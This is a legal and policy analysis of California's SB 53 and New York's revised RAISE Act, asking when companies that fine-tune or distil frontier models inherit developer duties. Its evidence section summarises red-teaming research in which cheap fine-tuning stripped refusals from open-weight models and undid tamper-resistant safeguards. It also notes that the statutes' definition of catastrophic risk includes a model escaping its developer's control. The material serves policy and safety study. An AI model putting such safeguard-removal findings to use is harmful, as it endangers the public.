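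Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so they have no written standard to follow. They must still decide when a modification is substantial, and the statute gives no guidance.

The July text required a developer to explain when a modification was large enough for it "to conduct additional assessments" as well as publish a report. The final text mentions only the disclosures. A large developer must summarise the assessments it has made under its framework, but how much it tests a new version depends mostly on what it has committed to in that framework.

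*More on SB 53* also argues that A appears to be responsible for updating its report when an unaffiliated company alters the model, even if A does not know about the change or the company is anonymous. It proposed a sentence to rule this out. In September, the trade associations similarly asked lawmakers to state that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified.

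Lawmakers did not add the sentence, but A has a good argument under the existing text. The duty arises when a frontier developer deploys the modified version, which means making it available to a third party. If B downloads the weights, fine-tunes them and offers the result to hospitals, B, not A, deploys that version. The concern is stronger when B fine-tunes the model through A's API. A then hosts the modified version and makes it available to B, and perhaps to B's customers, so A may well be deploying it.

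### What A must still consider

According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, would have required developers to take steps against downstream misuse, while SB 53 "does not impose downstream liability on those developers". This is right about the main difference. SB 53 neither forbids A to release a dangerous model nor requires A to install safeguards that keep working once B has the model.

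SB 53 still gives A reason to think about B. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving a frontier model. The incident must be one of three kinds: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The developer's activities include deployment, and making a model available for others to modify counts as deployment. A large developer that publishes its weights should therefore consider what people will do with them when it assesses catastrophic risk.

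If B's version is a frontier model, an attack carried out with it can be an incident "involving a frontier model", and A's decision to publish the weights may have contributed to that incident. If only B's own operations counted, B's version would not be a frontier model, and A could argue that the attack was outside the definition, even though almost all of the model's ability came from A's training. That result would be hard to reconcile with a law that treats modification as one of the purposes of deployment.

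In July, the trade associations told the committee that incident reporting was "infeasible for a developer who does not control the AI system involved". The final text eases this problem by starting the 15 days when the developer discovers the incident, so A does not have to monitor every downloaded copy. It also covers several kinds of incident only if they cause actual harm. The earlier text treated any unauthorised modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, but the final text requires that the modification result in death or bodily injury. Modifying open weights as the licence permits would not be unauthorised in any case.

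The duty covers incidents "pertaining to" one or more of the developer's own frontier models. An attack using B's version arguably pertains to A's model, since B's version is a modified copy of it. A would be wise to report such an attack if it learned of one, but A could argue that the wording doesn't require this.

### What lawmakers removed between July and September

The July bill covered far more models than the final law. A company became a large developer by training at least one foundation model above 10^26 FLOP, and its duties applied to all of its foundation models, including much smaller ones. The committee's July amendments also required large developers to have annual revenue of more than $100 million. A large developer could leave a small model out of its safety protocol if the model posed no material catastrophic risk, but it had to explain how it decided this.

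Under that version, if G distilled its flagship into a cheap general-purpose student, G would have had to assess the student or justify leaving it out. New York's June 2025 text covered such a student only if the distillation cost more than $5 million. California's July text had no minimum cost and no special definition of distillation. It covered the student as one of G's foundation models, however G had made it.

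The trade associations objected that the bill "inappropriately places the burden on developers" to justify leaving models out, and that it ignored small companies with dangerous models. In September, lawmakers met the first objection by removing foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill, which made the second more serious. The law now does not cover a small student model, even if its developer is one of the largest companies in the industry. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving such models.

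In the same period, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. But they widened the bill in one respect by giving basic duties to frontier developers below the threshold, whom the July amendments would have exempted completely. The trade associations' September letter incorrectly described the bill as covering frontier models only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue.

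The other large change concerned who could update the definitions. The July text let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from January 2027. The committee explained that the new definition could use a model's capabilities or a company's resources if compute became a poor guide. The Attorney General would have had to consult academics, industry and the open-source community, and to prefer definitions that a company could apply before training.

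If the Attorney General found that less well-resourced developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office had to send the Legislature a report with a proposal for managing the risk. It could not add those developers to the definition on its own, and this limit on its power mattered for companies like B and C.

The trade associations still thought the power too broad, arguing that the Attorney General should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" to decide whom the law covered, especially without expertise in the subject. In September, lawmakers removed the power and instead required the Department of Technology to send the Legislature recommended changes each year.

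The change affects who can resolve the dispute over B. In July, the counting rule was part of the definition that the Attorney General could revise, so a regulation could have stated whether a fine-tuner inherits the original developer's total. Now no agency can rewrite the definition, but a court can interpret it if the Attorney General sues a company that has fine-tuned someone else's model, and the Legislature can amend it.

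### The working group and finding (n)

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on regulating frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley led the group, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener based much of SB 53 on it, and the committee's two analyses quote it at length.

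The group was unenthusiastic about compute thresholds and concluded that, if lawmakers used them at all, they might work best as an "initial filter" to identify companies that deserved closer scrutiny. It recommended having a way to change the metrics as well as the threshold values, and it warned policymakers to watch how developers divided their computing between making models and running them. It pointed to the EU's AI Act, which also lets regulators consider a model's size, capabilities and number of users.

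SB 53 uses compute more rigidly than this. A foundation model below 10^26 FLOP is outside the law regardless of how it performs on capability tests, and only new legislation can bring it in. If the threshold were an initial filter, the models it selected would be reviewed further, and it would probably be lower to avoid missing too many.

The group liked thresholds based on a company's general characteristics even less, calling them "generally undesirable". It gave DeepSeek as an example of a small organisation that had developed an influential and potentially risky model. It also warned that such thresholds could bring in large companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. The hospital chain would be an example if fine-tuners inherited the original developer's compute total. The committee presented the revenue test as a response to the group's doubts about compute.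 The test protects small companies from the heavier duties, but it is the kind of threshold the group had advised against.

The group argued that a developer's disclosures should help others downstream in the supply chain decide how to "modify or implement safety practices". SB 53 partly achieves this, because B can read A's framework and risk assessment summaries before fine-tuning the model. But the statute does not require those documents to explain how easily fine-tuning weakens the safeguards, which is what B would most need to know.

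The group also proposed requiring developers to report serious incidents and letting downstream users report them voluntarily. SB 53 follows this closely. B can report an incident as a member of the public, but the Office of Emergency Services is only required to review reports from frontier developers.

In finding (n), one of the declarations at the start of the act, the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". An earlier version of the bill also declared that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP captured the current frontier and only "highly resourced developers", but the enacted text does not include that claim.

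Finding (n) creates no duties and does not mention fine-tuning or distillation. C's student is the kind of model the finding describes. B's assistant fits the description less well, because a small company modified it but its abilities come from a model at the frontier. *More on SB 53* treats the finding as a near-admission that the exemption for smaller developers is provisional. It also predicts that if large companies commonly customise other developers' models to avoid the law, California will try to regulate them too.

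## New York's 2026 rewrite and the law at the end of 2026

New York's distillation clause was in force for eight days. Governor Hochul had signed the 2025 RAISE Act on condition that legislators would rewrite it through a New York procedure called a chapter amendment. Under this procedure, described in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the governor signs a bill after negotiating changes to it, and the legislature then enacts those changes in a second bill. Senator Gounardes introduced the second bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on 8 January, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

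One clause of the amendment moved the 2025 Act's start date, which had just passed, to 1 January 2027. Another repeals the 2025 text on that same day and replaces it with a new article. The old duties will therefore have applied only during those eight days in March.

The new article is mostly SB 53 with New York agencies in place of California's. Its opening findings even list "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits of AI for New Yorkers. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the definition of a frontier model as lifted nearly verbatim. The article also adopts SB 53's $500 million revenue test and its counting rule, including the words "the developer applies". It drops New York's earlier cost tests, the distillation clause, and the rule that a company buying a model outright took on the seller's duties.

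New York therefore now has the same dispute as California over whether Company B, which fine-tunes A's model for hospitals, inherits A's compute total. Three published commentaries do not settle it. The law firm Davis Polk writes that the threshold includes later fine-tuning "applied to a preceding foundation model", but does not say who applies it. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to assess whether the law covers them. The National Law Review's compliance guide says that buying an ordinary AI application does not automatically make a business a developer, but that fine-tuning needs "closer assessment".

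### Why the distillation clause went

City & State (2025) reported that Hochul opened the negotiations in December 2025 with a proposal almost identical to SB 53. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), her draft replaced the original Act's text with the California wording. She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill if legislators refused. Assemblymember Bores negotiated a compromise that kept most of the California text and restored a few provisions from the RAISE Act.

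Hochul gave her reasons in the memorandum she issued when she signed the 2025 text, writing that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes this passage. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes both it and her next sentence, which describes the changes as "clarifications" and mentions published frameworks with standardised criteria, but neither sentence refers to distillation.

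Her complaint could also apply to the distillation clause, because nobody could say exactly when a student model had "similar or equivalent capabilities" to its teacher. But she was writing about large-scale models, and lawmakers can clarify a vague definition without deleting it. The clause more likely disappeared because the negotiations started from a California text that had never contained one, and the sponsors chose to fight for other things. Bores said the bill lost its whistleblower section because his office thought New York labour law mostly covered it already. MultiState's account of the deal gives no reason for dropping the distillation clause, which Bores had earlier called a response to DeepSeek.

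The 2026 amendment removed less from New York's law than Cooley's comparison implies. Cooley reports that the original law covered any model distilled from a frontier model, and that the amendment removed an audit requirement and whistleblower protections. Those provisions were in the bill introduced in March 2025, but before passing it in June, legislators dropped the audits and whistleblower protections and limited the distillation clause to projects costing more than $5 million.

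Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) makes a different mistake in reporting that the negotiated law has incident reporting rules for "both big and small models". The law distinguishes between big and small developers, and every model it covers took more than 10^26 FLOP to train.

### The $6 million distillation under both texts

When Companies G and C each spend $6 million distilling A's model, the rewrite changes the result for G, the laboratory that had already spent $300 million on frontier models, but not for C, the start-up. In these examples, G has more than $500 million in annual revenue, and computing costs one dollar per 10^18 operations. The table adds two $40 million fine-tunes of A's model, one by G and one by Company F, which is rich but has never trained a frontier model.

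| Project | Duties for the new model, 2025 text | Duties for the new model, 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| G distils A's model for $6 million | Full duties | None |
| C distils A's model for $6 million | None | None |
| G fine-tunes A's model for $40 million | Probably none | A transparency report, on a literal reading |
| F fine-tunes A's model for $40 million | None | None, unless F inherits A's total |

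The 2026 text does not cover G's student, because G trained it with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 6 percent of the threshold. The law would cover the student only if G spent more than $100 million on training it.

The answer may differ if G makes a student by deleting some of the weights of its own frontier model and retraining the rest. The original is then arguably a "preceding foundation model", so the counting rule would include the operations G used to train it.

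The rewrite helped the large laboratories. It did not help the start-ups whose defenders had attacked the distillation clause, since C had no duties before the rewrite and still has none.

The 2025 text covered G's student model and probably missed G's fine-tune. The 2026 text leaves out the student and, if read as literally as SB 53, requires a report on the fine-tune. The new result is easier to defend for the fine-tune. For the student, it assumes that a model trained with little computing is not very dangerous, and distillation is one of the main reasons to doubt that.

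### Who gained and who lost

*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that the amendment narrows the group of developers with the heavier duties. This holds for a laboratory that has raised a lot of money but earned little. If G had revenue of only $50 million, its $300 million of spending would still have made it a large developer in 2025, with a possible penalty of $10 million for a first violation. Now it would owe only the basic transparency report and incident reports, and it would not face civil penalties, which the Attorney General can seek only from large frontier developers.

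But dropping the cost test widened the law in another respect. At the price Heim and Koessler use, a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP costs $84 million. The 2025 text would not have covered the resulting model, because it cost less than $100 million, but the 2026 text does. The gap would have grown as computing became cheaper. At $0.50 per 10^18 FLOP, a developer could have trained a model with up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP without the 2025 text covering it.

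The change in the definition of harm matters to A if it publishes its weights. Under the 2025 text, A was answerable for a stranger's attack only if the stranger's conduct was a "probable consequence" of what A had done and two other conditions were met. Under the 2026 text, the test is whether there is a foreseeable and material risk that A's activities will "materially contribute" to a catastrophe. A can foresee that somebody will remove the refusals from a published model, even if a mass killing is not probable. A large developer's risk assessment should therefore include more attacks than before. The threshold for harm has also fallen, from 100 deaths or serious injuries to just over 50.

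However, A has fewer duties to act on what it finds. The amendment removed the ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk, so A can publish its assessment and then release the weights, as long as it follows its own framework. A also no longer has to test whether someone could use its model to create another frontier model. An attack using C's student model would not normally count as an incident, because the definition requires a frontier model to be involved.

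### What New York added to the California text

New York's most useful addition for modified models is the article's definition of a "person", which includes a "group of persons acting in concert". That phrase was in SB 1047 but is missing from SB 53's definitions. If a company has one subsidiary pre-train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another finish it with 2 × 10^25, New York's Attorney General can argue that the two are a single person that used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The definition does not help when the second company is an unrelated company that downloaded the model.

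Cooley's list of differences between the two laws omits this one but includes a registration duty, which California lacks. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts.

Registration makes the dispute over fine-tuning more consequential. If A's compute counted toward the total of a hospital chain with $2 billion in revenue, the chain would have to register as a large frontier developer and help pay for the regulator. It could also face penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, three times California's maximum.

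The penalty for failing to register almost certainly applies only to large frontier developers, because it refers to a filing "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from them. But the penalty is carelessly drafted. It charges "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing $1,000 a day, and the article never defines a large frontier model. Read alone, the sentence might cover a hospital that runs a downloaded copy of A's model.

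A developer must renew its statement every two years, after a material change, or "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred". The transfer requirement is all that remains of the old rule on sales. Suppose A sells its model to Company H, which has never trained one. Under the 2025 rule, H would have taken on A's duties. Under the new text, H is not a frontier developer, because it neither trained the model nor used the computing power. A must renew its filing, but the listed contents cover A's owners, not the model's buyer. The regulator decides what else the form must contain, so it could ask for H's name.

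After the sale, H could release a heavily modified version without a transparency report. A still has to report incidents pertaining to "its frontier models", but A could argue that the model is no longer one of them.

New York also kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, while California allows 15 days. A therefore has little time in New York to decide whether an attack using B's version pertains to A's own model. The amendment has no special rule for incidents involving models that outsiders have modified, but it lets a developer amend its first report.

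The law covers a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York. MultiState thinks this limit could help New York defend the Act against claims that it regulates business in other states. The limit is weak for open-weight models, because if one hospital in Buffalo runs an unmodified copy, the model is operating in New York, even if its developer has never done business there.

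Collecting a penalty from A would be difficult. Eden pointed out in January that the Act had no way to enforce its rules against a Chinese developer with no presence in the United States. The registration penalty doesn't change that, because a company with no American assets can ignore it too. The Attorney General could easily pursue a New York company that fine-tuned the Chinese model, but that company would probably have no duties under the Act.

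### An office that can make rules

California has no agency that can decide who inherits a compute total, but New York may. The amendment created an office in the Department of Financial Services, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), and authorised it to adopt rules to implement the article "as needed". Cooley notes that SB 53 gives its administering agency no similar power.

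DIGIT could use this power to specify whether a fine-tuner counts only its own operations or must add the original developer's. Either rule would interpret an ambiguous definition, which is a normal part of implementing a law. A rule that lowered the 10^26 threshold or restored the distillation clause would rewrite the definition, and a court would probably strike it down.

DIGIT may also consider additional reporting and publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It might require A to publish its training compute, so that B could calculate the sum if it had to. It might also ask how much fine-tuning it takes to remove a model's refusals. A requirement to report on G's distilled student models would be harder to justify, because the article applies only to frontier models. But DIGIT might ask how G uses its frontier models as teachers.

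By 4 December 2026, DIGIT did not appear to have proposed any rule on these definitions. In September, Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act to support its implementation, and said she would look for ways to build on the Act, according to local radio station WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The state opened the registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The department's guidance sets a deadline of 30 days after the end of each quarter for summaries of the risks from internal use.

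On the same day as the portal, Hochul opened a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. Neither Infobae nor The Paypers mentions a compute threshold for the centre's evaluations. The centre may therefore be free to test a distilled model that the Act does not cover, although its findings would not create duties for anyone.

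From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must also send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed and anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. DIGIT can use the report to recommend changes to the Act. As in California, the public can report incidents too, but DIGIT has to review only the reports that developers send.

New York left out California's finding (n), which says that smaller companies' models may one day need their own legislation. None of New York's ten findings concerns smaller models. The omission has no legal effect, and DIGIT can still raise the subject in its report. But the New York Legislature has deleted its one rule for small models without recording that the problem might return.

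### Enforcement, Congress and the other states

On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a new unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) warns that companies that only use AI are exposed, as well as developers. B's exposure comes from other laws, such as New York's requirement of reasonable data security, which protects the patient records in its hospital assistant regardless of the model's total compute.

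The larger threat to the definitions was federal action. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the 2025 Act, and in March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override those laws. Congress had not done so by 4 December, though Crowell & Moring wrote in late November that its new majorities were promising federal AI legislation.

The federal government could also go to court. According to an analysis on Mondaq, it might argue that the disclosure duties force developers to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and that a patchwork of state rules in effect dictates how a developer manages its model everywhere. Neither argument depends on how the law treats modified models. A court that accepted one could remove A's duties entirely, leaving none for B to inherit.

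In New York, DIGIT may let developers satisfy the incident reporting rule by complying with a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent. If that standard left out incidents involving modified versions of a model, DIGIT would have to decide whether New York's rule covers those incidents in order to judge whether the standard was still equivalent.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and also requires independent audits of developers' compliance. California and New York both let a large developer write its own standard for when a modified model needs a new report, and neither requires an outsider to check how the developer applies it. Auditors in Illinois could check this if SB 315 requires developers to set such a standard.

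California's definitions may change first. The Department of Technology must recommend any updates to them by 1 January 2027, the day New York's duties begin and a year before DIGIT's first report is due. The department could propose a sentence on whose computing counts, but only the Legislature can enact one. New York copied California's wording without tying its law to California's, so a California amendment would not change the New York text.

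## What cheap modification can change: the evidence

On the most natural reading of every text from SB 1047 to the 2026 RAISE Act, Company B can fine-tune A's model cheaply without taking on a developer's duties. So can someone who spends the same money on removing the model's refusals. Whether this is safe depends on what a small amount of further training can do. Experiments published in 2025 suggest that it can remove a model's safeguards almost completely, but that adding dangerous abilities the model lacked is much harder.

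### Removing safeguards

OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model in August 2025. It also fine-tuned a near-final version to comply with unsafe requests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The model's refusal rate fell to nearly 0 percent, and the model kept its general abilities on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

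Other open-weight models have the same weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed techniques meant to make safeguards resist tampering, and found that other researchers could consistently undo them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one adjustment of the weights). In the paper's own experiments on a fairly small model, 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two chips. At that rate, 500 steps would take less than an hour.

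B could do this by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ordinary Wikipedia text, one of the strongest existing safeguards against dangerous biological knowledge quickly stopped working. Williams and colleagues cite an earlier study in which fine-tuning on common, harmless data sets weakened the safeguards of both open models and models that customers fine-tuned through an API. They also cite a study in which researchers secretly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API until it followed harmful instructions. Keeping the weights private therefore gives A more, but not complete, control over B.

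### Adding dangerous abilities

Wallace and colleagues also tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined a skilled attacker with a seven-figure computing budget who could not train such a model from scratch. At $1 per 10^18 FLOP, that budget buys less than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the statutory threshold. Even SB 1047, which treated some fine-tuners as developers, would not have covered this attacker, because the work costs less than $10 million.

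The fine-tuned model did much better than the original on some biology tests. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the original scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent. Most of the improvement came from ending the refusals and from web browsing. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

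The fine-tuned version scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned version did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

In cybersecurity, the extra training raised the model's scores on professional-level hacking challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored 0 percent unless it received hints. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 percent of them. Most of its failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which OpenAI had already trained it extensively to avoid.

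According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even this fine-tuning did not bring the model to "High" capability in either field. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

OpenAI was evaluating a model it wanted to release, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a better-prepared attacker might draw more capability from it. They used a fairly small training dataset and gave the model only simple tools.

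The result is also better evidence about fine-tuning than about the safety of later models. Fine-tuning on a modest budget did not take this model far beyond where it started, but each new open-weight model starts from a higher level. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology in July 2025. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. If that gap held, open-weight models with comparable biological abilities would have appeared by mid-2026, and an attacker would only need to remove their refusals. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

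Earlier work found larger gains from cheap changes. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which most of the techniques examined, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools, improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP could score as well on a particular test as a model above the statutory threshold. OpenAI had already applied many of these techniques to gpt-oss before its experiment, which may explain why the experiment produced so little further gain.

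### Filtering the training data

Developers usually add safeguards late in training, and later fine-tuning can undo them. O'Brien and colleagues tried removing documents about dangerous biology before training, so that the model would never learn the material. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed and did not measurably harm unrelated abilities.

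They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

This is the best evidence that a safeguard can survive modification, but the attack was small by commercial standards. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, it used about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/1,800 of the compute used in the original training. B uses 1 percent of the compute that went into A's model, which is 18 times that proportion. It is unclear whether resistance depends on the proportion or on the absolute amount of text, so the experiment does not show that filtering would survive an ordinary commercial fine-tune of a frontier model.

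Filtering also removes only what the model remembers, so the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. Their main measure was multiple-choice questions about facts, which are weak evidence of whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

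OpenAI's results from filtering were less encouraging. It filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of biology in several data sets. But Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a model can still learn a fact after half the documents containing it are removed, though not after all of them are. Other differences in how the two models were trained could also have hidden the effect of these changes.

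Filtering has to happen before A trains its model, and B cannot add it later. Neither California nor New York requires it.

### What distillation transfers

Distillation can transfer broad abilities very cheaply, as DeepSeek's students showed after at most about $30,000 of fine-tuning each.

Wallace and colleagues found no such benefit in cybersecurity. They trained gpt-oss-120b on successful solutions to hacking challenges that a stronger model, a precursor to o3, had produced, and its score did not improve. Rewording the solutions in gpt-oss's own style did not help either. But their full training set contained only 264 challenges, compared with DeepSeek's 800,000 samples, and gpt-oss was already a capable model. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a company could achieve by distilling on DeepSeek's scale.

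A student model may also lack abilities that its training samples leave out. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers distilled models on filtered data to suppress particular abilities, and the suppression resisted some later fine-tuning. The students had at most 500 million weights, and the researchers tested up to 500 fine-tuning steps.

For Company C, a legislator would most want to know how much of a frontier model's dangerous knowledge a cheaply trained student model picks up. Neither DeepSeek's general tests nor OpenAI's small hacking experiment measured that. New York both enacted and repealed its distillation clause without this evidence.

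### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor makes a programming tool, and its models show how large a commercial modification can be. In March 2026, it launched Composer 2, a model for writing software. Users spotted references to Kimi, a model family from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described "an authorized commercial partnership" through the hosting company Fireworks AI.

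Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pre-training on mostly code data, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said that only about a quarter of the compute used for the finished model came from the base. Composer 2.5 starts from the same version of Kimi, and Cursor says that 85 percent of the compute was its own.

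Because both models have the same base, the improvement from one to the other comes from Cursor's work. The score rose from 61.7 to 69.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of tasks at a computer's command line, and from 73.7 to 79.8 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing software. The SWE-bench score is above the 77.8 percent reported for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and just below the 80.5 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, although GPT-5.5 is well ahead on Terminal-Bench. The Decoder reports that Composer 2.5 costs less than a dollar per task on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with up to eleven dollars for competitors, so other companies have good reason to copy the approach.

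In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush argues that reinforcement learning taught the model new ways to solve problems, citing the fact that its best result over several attempts improved along with its average. OpenAI found almost no such gain in its hacking experiment. Cursor, which trained Composer 2, had plenty of realistic tasks to train on and probably spent much more than OpenAI did on its experiment.

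Cursor has published only shares of compute, so any FLOP total is an estimate. Digital Applied (2026), a secondary source, says Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model uses 32 billion of its roughly one trillion weights for each token, which implies about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Build Fast with AI, a blog, describes a chart that attributes 7.5 percent of Composer 2.5's compute to Kimi K2 and another 7.5 percent to K2.5. On those figures, the K2.5 base would have taken about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, including K2's training.

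| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's share, according to Cursor | About 25% | 15% |
| Moonshot's compute, estimated | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Cursor's compute, estimated | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Total, estimated | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Actual FLOP count | Unknown | Unknown |
| Above SB 53's 10^26 threshold? | Probably not | Probably not |

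It is also unknown whether Cursor's shares are of operations, chip-hours or money, and whether they include the computing used to generate the model's practice attempts. But the true total for Composer 2.5 would have to be two and a half times the estimate to reach the threshold.

On these figures, Composer 2.5 is not a frontier model under SB 53. The dispute over whose computing power counts doesn't affect this, because Cursor is below the threshold even if all of Moonshot's compute is added to its own. Moonshot's model alone is at about 6 percent of the threshold. Neither company would have to publish a report about Composer 2.5 or tell California about an incident involving it.

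The dispute would matter if Cursor had done the same work on A's model. The total would then be 2.34 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the threshold, and Cursor would have performed about a seventh of it. For the real model, Composer 2.5, Europe's rule would clearly make Cursor the provider of the modified version, because Cursor used more than five times as much compute as the base, far above one third. Cursor therefore performed most of the computation, whereas legislators who relied on Heim and Koessler's much lower figures for fine-tuning could reasonably have assumed that the first developer would.

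Cursor might also argue that Composer is not a foundation model, because SB 53 requires a foundation model to be "designed for generality of output" and Composer specialises in software. The argument has some merit, but it would exempt a coding model however much compute its developer used, and a model that is good at code may also be good at cyberattacks. The question could soon matter, because Cursor says it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, that is about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the threshold.

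### Where the duties could go

Williams and colleagues compare several ways to decide when someone who modifies a model should have duties. A compute trigger is easy to measure and tends to apply to companies that can afford to comply. The main objection is that someone can remove a model's refusals with very little compute, and OpenAI's experiment supports this objection. A low trigger might have covered Cursor, but it would miss the dangerous change that needs the least compute.

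A trigger based on the type of modification could apply to anyone who alters a model's safety features, including by removing its refusals, or trains it on data about weapons. But the type of change does not show its extent, so the rule could burden people who make harmless adjustments. Developers may also find new techniques that the law does not list, and data about biological weapons is hard to separate from ordinary biology.

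Legislators could instead use the firm's size, measured by revenue or number of employees. Size is simple to check, and using it spares small companies, but Williams and colleagues consider it a poor guide to risk. A size test would cover a hospital chain that adapts a model to read medical records but exempt an individual who publishes a version of the model that no longer refuses requests.

A trigger based on risk best matches the laws' purpose. It might apply when a modified model performs much better on dangerous tasks, or when the original developer's safety case, its structured argument that the model is safe enough, no longer holds. But somebody has to test the modified model, which is impossible until it exists. A more general rule, covering anyone with reason to believe that a modification is dangerous, would need fewer updates but would leave companies unsure whether they are covered.

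Another option is to leave the duties with A. The law could require A to test how modifications might increase risk, leave a safety margin for later changes, vet customers who want to fine-tune its model, and monitor what they do. This keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on what leading developers already do. But many of these measures are impractical once the weights are public, and A cannot foresee every change. The regulator might also have no power over B, and A might respond by forbidding useful modifications.

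Legislators could also rely on tort law, which can require people who carelessly injure others to compensate them. Courts can apply its general duty of reasonable care to risks that no legislator anticipated, and developers are liable only if harm occurs. But courts develop the law slowly, and victims may struggle to prove carelessness because developers have most of the information. Liability is also a weak deterrent for catastrophes, since an individual who removes a model's refusals could not pay for a billion dollars of damage.

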